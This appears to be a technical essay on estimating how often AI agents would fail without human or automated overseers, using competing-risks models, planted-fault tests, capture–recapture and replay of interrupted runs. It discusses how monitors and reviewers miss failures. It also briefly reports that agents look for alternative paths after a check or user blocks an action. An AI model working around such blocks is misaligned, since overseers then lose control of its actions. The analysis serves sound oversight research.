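| Quantity | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 1,000 hours without early removal | 3.10 | 2.73 to 3.51 |
| Share of failures that a removal came before (q) | 31.8% | 27.0% to 36.9% |
| β | 4.44 | 2.08 to infinity |

On these estimates, a radio would last 323 hours on average, and early removals happened about 82% of the way to failure. If the fitted model is right, an analyst who treated the removals as unrelated to failure would have estimated only about 2.2 failures per 1,000 hours.

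The weak point is the 107 radios that worked when tested. The model treats each as on its way to failure, and the infinite upper limit for β means the data can't rule out that every one was about to fail. But the data also don't show how long any of them would have lasted, so some of the removals could have been false alarms, in radios that would have worked for hundreds of hours more.

The estimated lifetime also depends on the assumed shape of the failure distribution. Lindqvist and Skogsrud fitted the same radios with a different random signs model, in which wear drifts randomly upwards, triggering a warning at one level and a failure at a higher one. Their estimate of q was almost the same, 32.3%, but their parameters imply an average life of about 370 hours. They concede that the repair alert model seems to fit much better, and say it is unclear whether the radios meet Cooke's condition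 during the first 100 hours.

Leaving out the radios that reached 630 hours also changes the estimate substantially. An earlier analysis by Lindqvist and colleagues did so and put the failure rate at 4.46 per 1,000 hours, 44% higher than the estimate that includes them. Only 12% of the radios reached the cut-off, whereas 96% of runs in the invented company end without a failure or an intervention.

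### The delay-time and alert-delay models

In the delay-time model, which Hokstad and Jensen introduced in 1998, the crew's success depends on how long the warning lasts. Dauxois, Jomhoori and Yousefzadeh (2014), in *Testing an "Exponential Delay Time model" against a "Random Sign Censoring model"*, describe it as follows. At time U, the machine's wear crosses a threshold. The machine would fail after a further time V, and the crew would service it after a further time W, so

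X = U + V and Z = U + W,

with U, V and W independent of one another. Once the machine crosses the threshold, there is a race between the failure and the crew.

Suppose an agent's failures give an average of 4 minutes' warning and overseers take an average of 1 minute to react, with both times exponentially distributed. The overseers then catch 80% of failures, and the ones they miss had an average warning of only 0.8 minutes. Recorded failures therefore come 3.2 minutes earlier, on average, than all failures would have without overseers, which biases the recorded failure times. If U, the time until the warning starts, is also exponentially distributed, overseers catch a larger share of later failures, because those tend to have had longer warnings.

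When all three times are exponentially distributed, the delay-time model predicts that services and recorded failures have the same timing, whereas under random signs censoring services come earlier. Dauxois and colleagues built a statistical test on this difference and applied it to records from 1968 to 1989 for two compressors at a Norwegian ammonia plant. Of the 338 periods of operation, 91 ended in a critical failure and 247 in a non-critical one, which they treated as preventive maintenance. The test found no significant difference in timing (p = 0.37), and they concluded that the delay-time model was preferable for this plant.

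The test would probably have detected some kinds of random signs censoring. In simulations where the crew stepped in at a uniformly random moment before the failure, the test found the difference 99% of the time with 200 uncensored observations. When another source of censoring hid half the observations, the detection rate fell to 74%. The censoring would be much harder to detect if the crew always acted just before the failure, because its services and the recorded failures would have almost the same timing.

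Dijoux and Gaudoin (2009), in *The alert-delay competing risks model for maintenance analysis*, proposed the alert-delay model, which fits some maintenance data sets that the delay-time and repair alert models could not. Langseth and Lindqvist (2004), in *Competing risks for repairable systems*, report Bunea and Bedford's conclusion that using the wrong model can substantially affect maintenance planning, and advise consulting people who know the equipment before choosing one.

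### Do an agent's failures give warning?

An analyst who applies random signs censoring to an AI agent has to assume that warning signs precede failures, that an overseer's chance of noticing these signs doesn't depend on how long the agent has run, and that every interrupted run would eventually have failed.

Machines often wear out gradually, but an agent can work well for 20 minutes and then delete a database with a single command. If the agent asks for permission first, the request serves as a warning only if the user reads it, and the Claude Code users in Anthropic's study approved 97% of permission requests.

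The model can still hold if some failures give no warning. Suppose that 130 of the company's 144 would-be failures give some warning, and overseers notice 120 of those. The catch rate is 120/144, or 83%, and it is constant if the sudden failures are spread over the run in the same way as the others. It isn't constant if the sudden failures cluster at one stage. For example, an agent that usually deploys its code in the last five minutes might have most of its sudden failures then, and overseers would catch a smaller share of the late failures, however alert they were.

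### Overseers who tire

People's attention tends to decline as they watch. The assumption still holds if an overseer watches many short runs and gets tired over the course of a day, because the catch rate is lower in the afternoon but about the same at minute 5 of any run as at minute 25. The assumption fails if overseers lose concentration during a run.

Suppose that 72 of the company's 144 would-be failures are due in the first 15 minutes and the other 72 in the last 15, and that overseers catch 68 of the early ones but only 52 of the late ones.

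| | Would-be failures | Caught | Catch rate | Recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 15 minutes | 72 | 68 | 94% | 4 |
| Last 15 minutes | 72 | 52 | 72% | 20 |
| Whole run | 144 | 120 | 83% | 24 |

The log still contains 24 failures and 400 interventions. But an analyst who assumed a constant catch rate would conclude that the agent is five times as likely to fail in the second half of a run, even though it is equally likely to fail in both halves. The company might then refuse to give the agent longer jobs because of a weakness in the overseers.

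The estimated number of failures can also be wrong. If the company measured the catch rate using only problems that appeared early in a run, it would get 68/72, or 94%. Dividing the 24 recorded failures by 1 − 68/72 gives 432 would-be failures, three times the true number. Measuring the catch rate using only late problems would give 86 would-be failures.

Cooke's condition doesn't detect the overseers' tiredness. If the 280 needless interventions are spread evenly over the run, the log contains at least 52% of the interventions by minute 15, but only 17% of the failures. Tired overseers let more late failures through, so the recorded failures come later and the condition is easier to meet. The condition is more likely to detect overseers who start slowly, such as people who need ten minutes to understand what the agent is doing.

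Even if the catch rate is constant over time, it may differ between kinds of failure. In the earlier example, overseers caught 30 of the 32 would-be severe failures, or 94%. Applying the overall catch rate of 83% to the 2 recorded severe failures gives an estimate of 12 would-be severe failures, when the true number is 32.

### Interruptions that averted nothing

The third assumption is the hardest to defend. A machine left in service will break at some point, so it is usually safe to assume that a serviced machine would have failed eventually. For the company's estimate, "eventually" has to mean before the agent's job ends, but the job lasts only 30 minutes and most runs finish without failing.

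Even maintenance records don't always support the assumption in this stricter sense. In the offshore equipment database that Langseth and Lindqvist used in 2004, a "degraded" failure may develop into a critical failure in time, and an "incipient" failure could become degraded or critical in the near future if nobody attends to it. Neither definition requires that a critical failure would have followed by a given date.

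In the invented company, 280 of the 400 interventions were unnecessary. An analyst who takes the model literally counts all 400 as averted failures and gets a catch rate of 400/424, or 94%, and an unsupervised failure rate of 4.24%. The true figures are 83% and 1.44%. The 4.24% estimate equals Peterson's upper bound, so assuming a constant catch rate does not narrow the range.

The analyst could instead treat the 9,576 successful runs like the radios that reached 630 hours, as if each would have failed later had the job continued. The analyst would then have to estimate the whole failure distribution from the first half-hour, when only 4% of runs end in a failure or an intervention, so the answer would depend mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution.

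Needless interventions also make Cooke's condition a less reliable test of whether the catch rate is constant. Suppose overseers catch exactly five in six failures throughout the run, and 72 of the 120 necessary interventions come by minute 15. If all 280 needless interventions come later, perhaps because users like to do the final steps themselves, then by minute 15 the log contains 18% of the interventions and half the failures. The log doesn't meet the condition, even though the catch rate is constant. Needless interventions early in a run can also hide a change in the catch rate.

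If the company recorded why overseers stepped in, it could remove some of the needless interventions before calculating the estimate. Removing 200 of the 280 would lower the estimate to 224 failures in 10,000 runs, or 2.24%. The other 80 are harder to remove because they probably include runs in which the agent appeared to be in trouble but would have recovered.

If overseers catch a constant share of the real failures, the 24 recorded failures still show when the agent tends to fail, however many interventions were needless. The company also doesn't need to identify which interventions were needless if it can find out the catch rate in some other way. If the catch rate is five in six, or about 83%, the agent would have failed 24/(1 − 5/6) = 144 times without supervision, and this calculation doesn't use the 400 interventions.

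## How can an overseer's catch rate be measured?

If a company knows its overseers' catch rate c, it can estimate how often the agent would have failed alone by dividing the number of recorded failures by 1 − c. The same formula works for failure rates, because the observed and unsupervised rates are shares of the same runs. The invented company has recorded 24 failures, so it only needs to know c:

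| Catch rate | Correction factor, 1/(1 − c) | Unsupervised failures | Unsupervised failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 27 | 0.27% |
| 50% | 2 | 48 | 0.48% |
| 83.3% | 6 | 144 | 1.44% |
| 90% | 10 | 240 | 2.40% |
| 94.3% | 17.7 | 424 | 4.24% |

The last row gives Peterson's upper bound on the catch rate, which assumes that all 400 interventions averted a failure. If a test of the overseers gave a catch rate of 97%, the company would know that the test failures were easier to catch than the real ones.

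Small errors in the catch rate c matter much more when c is high. Overstating c by two percentage points raises the estimated failure rate by about 2% if the true catch rate is 10%, but by 25% if it is 90%.

The formula also assumes that the log contains every failure that got past the overseers, that c is the catch rate for the failures this agent actually produces, and that catching a failure prevents it.

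### When a catch doesn't prevent the failure

An agent may try another approach after a refusal. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, when the automated check blocks an action, it returns an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for alternative paths after a user denies permission.

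A company that wants a failure rate per run needs a catch rate per run, which can differ widely from the catch rate per action. Suppose a check blocks 89% of dangerous actions, and an agent tries to reach the same harmful result in three different ways. If the check's three decisions are independent, it blocks all three attempts with a probability of 0.89³, or 70%. The correction factor for such runs is 3.4, whereas a catch rate of 89% would give 9.1. The catch rate per action can also be too low. If a failure takes three bad steps and stopping any one of them prevents it, an overseer who catches only 14% of bad steps will prevent 36% of these failures, again assuming independence.

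Overseers may also notice a problem and fail to fix it. If the company's overseers noticed 120 of 144 would-be failures but 10 of those happened anyway, the log would contain 34 failures. Counting all 120 as catches would mean multiplying by six, which gives 204 unsupervised failures instead of 144. The company should count only the 110 prevented failures as catches, which gives 34/(1 − 110/144) = 144. It should also leave out any failures that an intervention caused, since they would not have happened without supervision.

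The formula can be accurate when its assumptions hold. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that tracks where an agent's files came from. The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 actions that broke the user's rules. With the monitor blocking actions, one agent's rate of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The paper does not apply the correction, but dividing 5.0% by 1 − 0.892 gives 46%, close to the 43.3% measured without the monitor. The test favoured the formula because the violations used to measure the catch rate came from the same set of tasks as the agent's runs.

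### Anthropic's planted commands

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant a known number of faults and count how many the overseers stop. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers before it made the automated check the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired them for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

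The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate for these commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

The correction factor is 1.16 for the testers and 9.1 for the automated check. It is larger for the check because a better overseer catches more failures, so the observed rate understates the unsupervised rate by more. For example, an observed failure rate of 0.24% corresponds to an unsupervised rate of 0.28% if people like these testers supervise the agent, and about 2.2% if the automated check does.

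The testers' fatigue hardly affects the correction. A drop in their catch rate from 17% to 5% lowers the correction factor only from 1.20 to 1.05, because most failures stay in the log at either rate. If the check's catch rate fell by the same 12 points, from 89% to 77%, its factor would fall from 9.1 to 4.3.

### Do paid testers behave like real users?

The testers had less to lose than real users, since the code wasn't theirs, but people who know they're being evaluated may be more careful than usual. The experiment can't show which effect was larger.

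The 97% approval rate among real users (Anthropic earlier put it at 93%) doesn't show how often they catch dangerous prompts, because most prompts are harmless and a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. However, testers late in a session refused only about 5% of clearly dangerous prompts, close to the 3% of all prompts that real users refuse. If the testers refused ordinary prompts about as often as real users do, by the end they could barely tell dangerous prompts from ordinary ones.

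Many real users turn off some or all permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of sessions start with prompts bypassed. If dangerous commands are equally common in those sessions and the others, and users catch 13.6% of them in the others, the overall catch rate is about 10%.

In records of real reviews, a rising approval rate can mean either that reviewers have become less careful or that the agents' work has improved. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, and they wrote 22% fewer comments per review. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects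 fell. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no direct measure of the agents' code quality and could not rule out that it had improved. Planted faults avoid this ambiguity, because the researcher knows how many there are and can keep their difficulty constant.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous and had nothing to do with the tester's work. An agent's natural mistakes often look like reasonable steps in the task, so overseers may find them harder to notice.

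Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted subtler faults. They asked 36 people to write six short Python functions with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code passed the automated checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants could read the code, run their own tests and question the agent before handing it over. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. (In four other cases they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.)

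The catch rate varied widely between defects. Nine of 12 participants fixed a billing function that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. The correction factor would be 4 for the billing defect and 1.1 for the timetable defect. The catch rate also depended on skill, with beginners fixing 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%.

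Asking overseers how many failures they catch would not help much. In 79% of the cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company would probably log such runs as successes, which breaks the assumption that the log contains every failure that got through. If the log contains only half of those failures, the corrected estimate will be half of what it should be, even if the company has measured the catch rate accurately.

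Catch rates vary as much outside programming. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked an average of 60% of those seven. They blocked 79% of attempts to post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% of calls to the airport to confirm a flight. Some of them may not have minded the call, in which case the low figure reflects disagreement about what counts as a failure.

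A company should therefore plant different kinds of fault and correct for each kind separately. The invented company's overseers caught 93.75% of would-be severe failures but only about 80% of the others. If the company planted only severe faults, it would apply the 93.75% catch rate to all 24 recorded failures and estimate 24/(1 − 0.9375) = 384 unsupervised failures, when the true number is 144. Correcting the 2 recorded severe failures and the 22 others separately gives 32 + 112 = 144.

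Airports have long experience with planted faults. At many of them, software projects pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags and records how many the screeners detect. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport detected 88%. But 51 screeners there rated a sample of the images and judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners had detected all the flawed or unrealistic images, they would have detected only 82% of the realistic ones, and the correction factor would fall from 8.3 to 5.5. Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider the system useful, since two-thirds of the images looked realistic.

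### Tests that make overseers more alert

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. The correction factor for the same people would be 14 in the first setting and 3.3 in the second. If the invented company planted a fault in half of its test runs, it would probably overestimate its overseers' catch rate in ordinary work, where 1.44% of runs would fail if no one intervened.

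Differences in the share of unsafe requests may partly explain why catch rates vary so much between studies. Hossain and colleagues also asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With a conventional permission prompt, participants refused 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the rate among Anthropic's testers, who each saw a single planted command. The studies also differed in their participants, tasks and commands, so the share of unsafe requests may not be the main reason.

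The design of the prompt also affected the catch rate. Another group in the same study saw the user's original instructions, the relevant earlier steps and a statement of what the action would do, and refused 76% of unsafe requests. Much of the improvement came from the added information. The higher catch rate raises the correction factor from 1.8 to 4.1, so a company that redesigns its permission prompts has to measure the catch rate again, even if its overseers are the same people.

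Planting faults to measure the catch rate can change it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a letter T among similar shapes in displays of which only 10% contained one. The students were better at finding the T in these displays when 50 extra displays containing a T were mixed in. When there were two possible targets, students improved mainly at finding the one that appeared more often in the extra displays. Further experiments suggested that the students improved because the target seemed more common, and not simply because they received feedback.

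Something similar may have happened in *Looks Fine to Me*. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants which of their solutions had failed, and the share of silent defects participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Dissanayake and colleagues say practice could also have contributed. The effect of a warning may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the defect, though that last figure comes from six people.

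Continuous testing largely avoids this problem. If the company plants faults throughout the year, the extra alertness affects both the test and the log, so the measured catch rate applies to that year's failures. If it tests for one week in December and applies the result to the previous 11 months, it will probably overestimate the catch rate and therefore the agent's unsupervised failure rate.

### Capture–recapture

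A company may be able to estimate the catch rate without planting anything if two overseers judge the same actions independently. This method, called capture–recapture, comes from ecology. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces it to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord, and to Lincoln, who reinvented it in 1930 to count waterfowl. A biologist catches some fish, marks and releases them, and later takes a second catch. If 10% of the second catch are marked, the first catch probably contained about 10% of the population.

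With two overseers, A and B, the share of B's catches that A also caught estimates A's catch rate. The number of failures that both missed is then

neither = (only A × only B) / both.

*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes the same use for two inspectors looking for defects and lists the three counts on the right as required.

Suppose the invented company runs an automated check silently alongside its overseers. The check flags 60 of the 120 would-be failures that overseers stop and 12 of the 24 that they miss. Both therefore catch 60, the overseers alone catch another 60, and the check alone catches 12. The estimated number that neither caught is 60 × 12/60 = 12. This brings the estimated total to 144, which matches the true total of 120 + 24.

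The overseer and the check must judge the same action before either stops it, since a check can't flag something that an interrupted agent never did. Somebody must also confirm that each catch would really have been a failure. If the company counted all 400 interventions as catches, the same calculation would give a total of 400 × 72/60 = 480, which is more than the maximum of 424 possible given its log.

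Anthropic's experiment provides a good test of the method, because the true number of dangerous commands is known. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
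| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic did not apply capture–recapture to these counts. Applying it gives an estimate of 800 × 6/137 ≈ 35 commands that both the tester and the check missed. The true number is 110, about three times the estimate.

The assumption of independence fails because testers and the check tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If testers' decisions had been independent of the check's, these percentages would have been about equal.

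This matters little if the company only needs the total number of dangerous commands, because the estimate of 978 is only 7% below the true 1,053. It matters more if the company uses the estimated catch rate, which is 96% (137 out of 143) when the check really caught 89%. That error raises the correction factor from 9.1 to 24. A company that took the 116 commands it knew had got past the check and multiplied by 24 would estimate about 2,800 dangerous commands instead of 1,053.

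Epidemiologists often have the same problem. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) says that lists of patients or residents frequently overlap more than they would if they were independent, which makes the estimated total too low. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) mentions cancer registries that compare death certificates with hospital records. Severe cases are more likely to appear in both.

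Obvious failures correspond to severe cases. Suppose there are 100 obvious failures and 100 subtle ones, and two overseers each independently catch 90% of the obvious failures and 10% of the subtle ones. Both overseers catch the same 82 failures, each catches 18 that the other misses, and both miss the remaining 82. The formula estimates 18 × 18/82, or about 4 missed failures. Applying it to each group separately gives the correct numbers, 1 obvious failure and 81 subtle ones.

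*Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) uses this idea, assuming independence only among cases that are alike on recorded features. The method works if the company can record what makes a failure hard to notice. Unrecorded differences will bias the result, as they do when the company weights the log for the cues that overseers react to.

Sun and colleagues instead set limits on how strongly the two lists depend on each other. They use the odds ratio θ, which compares A's odds of catching a failure that B caught with A's odds of catching one that B missed. The formula becomes

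neither = θ × (only A × only B) / both.

Independence means θ is 1. In Anthropic's experiment it was 3.1. An analyst who didn't know this but was confident θ lay between 1 and 5 would estimate that both had missed between 35 and 175 commands, a range that includes the true 110. The three observed counts can't narrow the range, because every value of θ fits them perfectly.

### Test sets made from failures that somebody noticed

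A test set can contain the same dependence even without capture–recapture. Anthropic's earlier evaluation of the automated check used 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. The actions came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set could not include actions that nobody noticed.

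In the experiment with paid testers, the check missed 11% of all the planted commands but only 4% (6 of 143) of those the testers refused, so counting only the refused commands would have understated the miss rate. The true miss rate for real overreaching actions may likewise be higher than the measured 17%. Anthropic also tuned the check on the 52 real actions, so it may perform better on them than it would on new ones. With so few actions, sampling error alone means the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

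In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. A person reading the same conversation could easily make the same mistake, and then the action would never reach the test set.

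The check has no single catch rate that a company could look up:

| Test set | Missed by the check | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Commands planted in the testers' sessions | 11% | 9.1 |
| 52 real actions that somebody denied or flagged | 17% | 5.9 |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | 17.5 |
| Synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements to the check | 7% | 14.3 |

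Some of the variation comes from changes to the check between tests. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate in real use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a miss rate of 81% on deliberately ambiguous tasks, which they attribute to their choice of tasks.

All these tests concern dangerous actions, but many failures don't involve one. The check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, so it isn't meant to catch ordinary bugs. If half of a company's would-be failures were ordinary bugs, and the check caught none of them and 89% of the rest, its overall catch rate would be about 45% and the correction factor would be 1.8.

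To include failures that nobody noticed, the company could ask engineers to review a random sample of uninterrupted runs. Only about one in 400 of those runs contains a failure, so the engineers would have to review many runs to find a few failures, and they would miss some too.

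## Can an interrupted run be replayed without the interruption?

A company can sometimes replay an interrupted run to find out how it would have ended. Engineers restore the state from just before the intervention, in a simulator or a copy of the environment, and let the agent continue without an overseer. They have to assume that the restored environment behaves as the real one would have, but they don't need to assume anything about why the overseer stepped in.

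### From replays to a failure rate

Suppose an agent has done N runs, of which F ended in a recorded failure, and engineers replay each interrupted run k times. If fᵢ of the k continuations of run i fail, then fᵢ/k estimates the probability that this run would have failed. The estimated unsupervised failure rate is

(F + Σ fᵢ/k) / N,

where the sum covers all the interrupted runs. The invented company could replay its 400 interrupted runs five times each, which makes 2,000 continuations. If 600 of them fail, the sum is 600/5 = 120, and the estimate is (24 + 120)/10,000 = 1.44%, the true rate.

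The formula uses probabilities because a language model's output is partly random. From the same starting point, an agent might delete a file in one continuation and back it up in the next. A single continuation is therefore weak evidence of whether an intervention was needed. If a run had a 30% chance of failing without the intervention, about 70% of continuations would succeed and make the intervention look unnecessary.

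One replay per run is enough to estimate the overall failure rate, because errors in both directions tend to cancel out across runs. If each of 400 interrupted runs had a 30% chance of failing, replaying each once would give a standard error of about 9 failures, compared with about 4 for five replays each. A company that can run only 400 replays would do better to replay all 400 runs once than 80 runs five times, since those 80 might not be typical.

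The replay has to begin at the first intervention. If the engineers restart the job from the beginning, the agent may never get into the same trouble. If the 400 jobs were no harder than average, only about 6 would fail on a fresh attempt, instead of 120. If the engineers start after the first intervention, the agent keeps the benefit of the overseer's help. The engineers also need to replay runs in which an overseer blocked one action and the agent then finished the job, even though the log may list them as successes.

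Some runs can't be restored. Suppose the engineers can replay 300 of the 400 and estimate that 80 would have failed. Applying Peterson's bounds to the other 100 gives between 104 and 204 failures in total, or 1.04% to 2.04%. Assuming that the other 100 would have failed equally often gives 1.31%. But runs on live systems are among the hardest to copy and may well be the most dangerous.

### Waymo's simulated contacts

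*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) applies replay to self-driving cars around Phoenix, Arizona. The cars drove 6.1 million miles with a trained operator at the wheel in 2019, and 65,000 miles without an operator from January 2019 to September 2020. The study counts every contact with an object or person, even when a pedestrian walks into a stationary car.

Schwall and colleagues report 18 actual contacts and 29 from simulations of what would have happened without the operators' takeovers. Two of the 29 also involved a real contact, so 20 contacts actually happened. In those two, the operator had taken over before the contact, and the simulation showed a somewhat worse outcome without the takeover.

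One actual contact happened without an operator. Excluding it leaves 19 contacts in 6.1 million supervised miles, or 3.1 per million. Without supervision, an estimated 46 contacts would have happened over the same miles, or 7.5 per million. On these figures, the operators prevented 59% of the contacts.

Supervision also changed which kinds of contact appeared on the record:

| Kind of contact | Actual | Simulated |
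|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled (crossing or turning vehicles) | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hitting the stopped car | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

In all 14 actual rear-end contacts, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car, and an operator can do little to prevent that. Operators were much better at avoiding vehicles that crossed the car's path, so an analyst who saw only the actual contacts would have missed most of the risk at junctions. Of the eight most severe events, which had an actual or expected airbag deployment, five were simulated, and four of those five were angled collisions.

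### How the simulation worked

The simulation started from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the operator took over, and ran the driving software on the car's recorded sensor data. Waymo used the software version that had been driving at the time. A newer version could have made the results misleading, because engineers had used these takeovers to improve it.

The researchers then compared the car's simulated path with the recorded paths of other road users. If the paths overlapped, there might have been a collision, unless the other road user reacted in time. Suppose a Waymo car slows for a pedestrian on the pavement, and the operator takes over and speeds up again because the pedestrian isn't going to cross. The driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation, the Waymo car keeps slowing, so the recorded car behind seems to drive into it. If the Waymo car had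 really kept slowing, that driver would probably have slowed too.

When the simulated car's path overlapped another road user's recorded path, the researchers replaced the recorded path with one generated by a model of how people avoid collisions. The model includes a response time and limits on braking and steering, and Waymo calibrated it with data on real collisions and near-collisions. If the simulation still produced contact, the researchers estimated its severity from what the car hit and the speed and angle of impact.

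Some results depend on a judgement about how one person would react. In one case, a car was driving towards the Waymo car on the wrong side of the road at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped in its lane and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour, because the researchers assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve.

In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, Waymo (2020) argues that this kind of estimate is highly credible because the software was driving nearly all the time. Waymo had to simulate only the moments when an operator took over, and each simulation covered a few seconds.

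### One response for every driver

More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. A disengagement here means any exit from automated driving, which is broader than the definition in California's old reports. If the percentage refers to the same 6.1 million miles, in which the simulation found 29 contacts, there were more than 29,000 disengagements. The estimate is therefore sensitive to small errors. If the simulation missed a contact in one of every 1,000 disengagements, it missed at least 29 contacts, as many as it found.

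The model of other road users could cause such errors because it always gives the same response to the same situation. Suppose that after a certain kind of disengagement, 98 in 100 drivers would have braked in time. A model of a typical driver always brakes in time, so each event counts as 0 contacts instead of 0.02. Over a thousand such events, the simulation would show no contacts when about 20 would be expected. These errors tend to cancel out across runs when an AI agent continues at random, but not when a model always picks the typical response.

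The model can also predict a contact that some drivers would have avoided. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error. They suggest that assigning each event a probability of contact could improve the method, and say they reported single responses for simplicity and transparency. But disengagements with no simulated contact outnumber those with a simulated contact by about a thousand to one, so there are far more chances to miss a contact than to predict a false one. The model of human reactions is also applied only to disengagements with overlapping paths, so it can rule out a contact but can't add one where the paths didn't overlap.

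Outsiders can't easily check how large these errors are, since the model is proprietary. The mileage was also too small to estimate how often the cars would cause serious injuries.

### Checking the simulator

Waymo uses closed-course tests to check that its simulated car brakes like the real one. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a similar check, which compares simulated outcomes with the same software's outcomes on a test track. These tests help validate the car's behaviour but show less about how a distracted road user would have reacted to it.

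Assumptions about other drivers can determine the result. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) describes a simulation in which one car brakes and another follows it. In a pilot experiment with the default settings for the following driver, the cars never touched because that driver always kept a very large gap. The main experiment therefore used drivers ranging from timid to aggressive.

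Each real drive happens only once, so researchers can't compare a replay with what would actually have happened otherwise. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) instead runs the same simulated world several times, varying the car's actions. Researchers can then test predictions against the actual outcomes, but only within the simulator.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving tests. These differences can make a simulator miss real failures or report failures that would not happen on the road. Although 94% of the studies reported some validation or measurement, only 61 combined different kinds of measure, such as the accuracy of sensor images and the number of collisions. Even those 61 did not necessarily show which differences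 changed a test's result. A simulator with realistic images could still predict the wrong number of collisions, so comparing its predictions with Waymo's later driverless record is a more direct test.

### Replaying software agents

Engineers can often copy a software agent's files and databases exactly, but they can't copy a busy road junction that way. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a simulated back office for an online shop, where AI agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records. It tests whether another AI model can find an agent's decisive mistake and fix it with a single action. Engineers can use the same method to estimate what an agent would have done alone.

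To restore a state, their software repeats the agent's recorded actions from the start and checks that every result matches the original byte for byte. It then replaces one of the agent's actions with a new one, and the same agent continues with the same settings until it finishes or runs out of steps. The software does this five times. An automatic check compares the final refunds, cancellations, stock movements and emails with the correct ones, so nobody has to judge whether the agent succeeded.

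Some continuations would have succeeded without the new action, so Canale and Soulis also run a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action at the same step and then continues, again five times. The score is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the placebo. In one failed run, a model proposed changing a refund at step 42, and all five continuations with that change failed. The placebo succeeded three times out of five, so the change had made things worse, which the five failures alone could not have shown.

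A company can also use the placebo as the replay of an interrupted run. The failure rate in these replays estimates how often the agent would have failed if the overseer had let the action through.

### Runs that could go either way

Canale and Soulis started with 78 failed runs and 65 successful ones. All the failures came from tasks that the same agent failed in at least two of three fresh attempts. The researchers replayed each run five times from its first irreversible action, such as a refund. They kept a failed run only if at most one continuation succeeded, and a successful run only if at least four did. This filter removed 16 failures and 24 successes.

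A benchmark needs stable test cases, so removing unstable ones makes sense, but a company estimating a failure rate should keep them because leaving them out would bias the estimate. For example, a run that fails in two of five continuations adds 0.4 to the sum.

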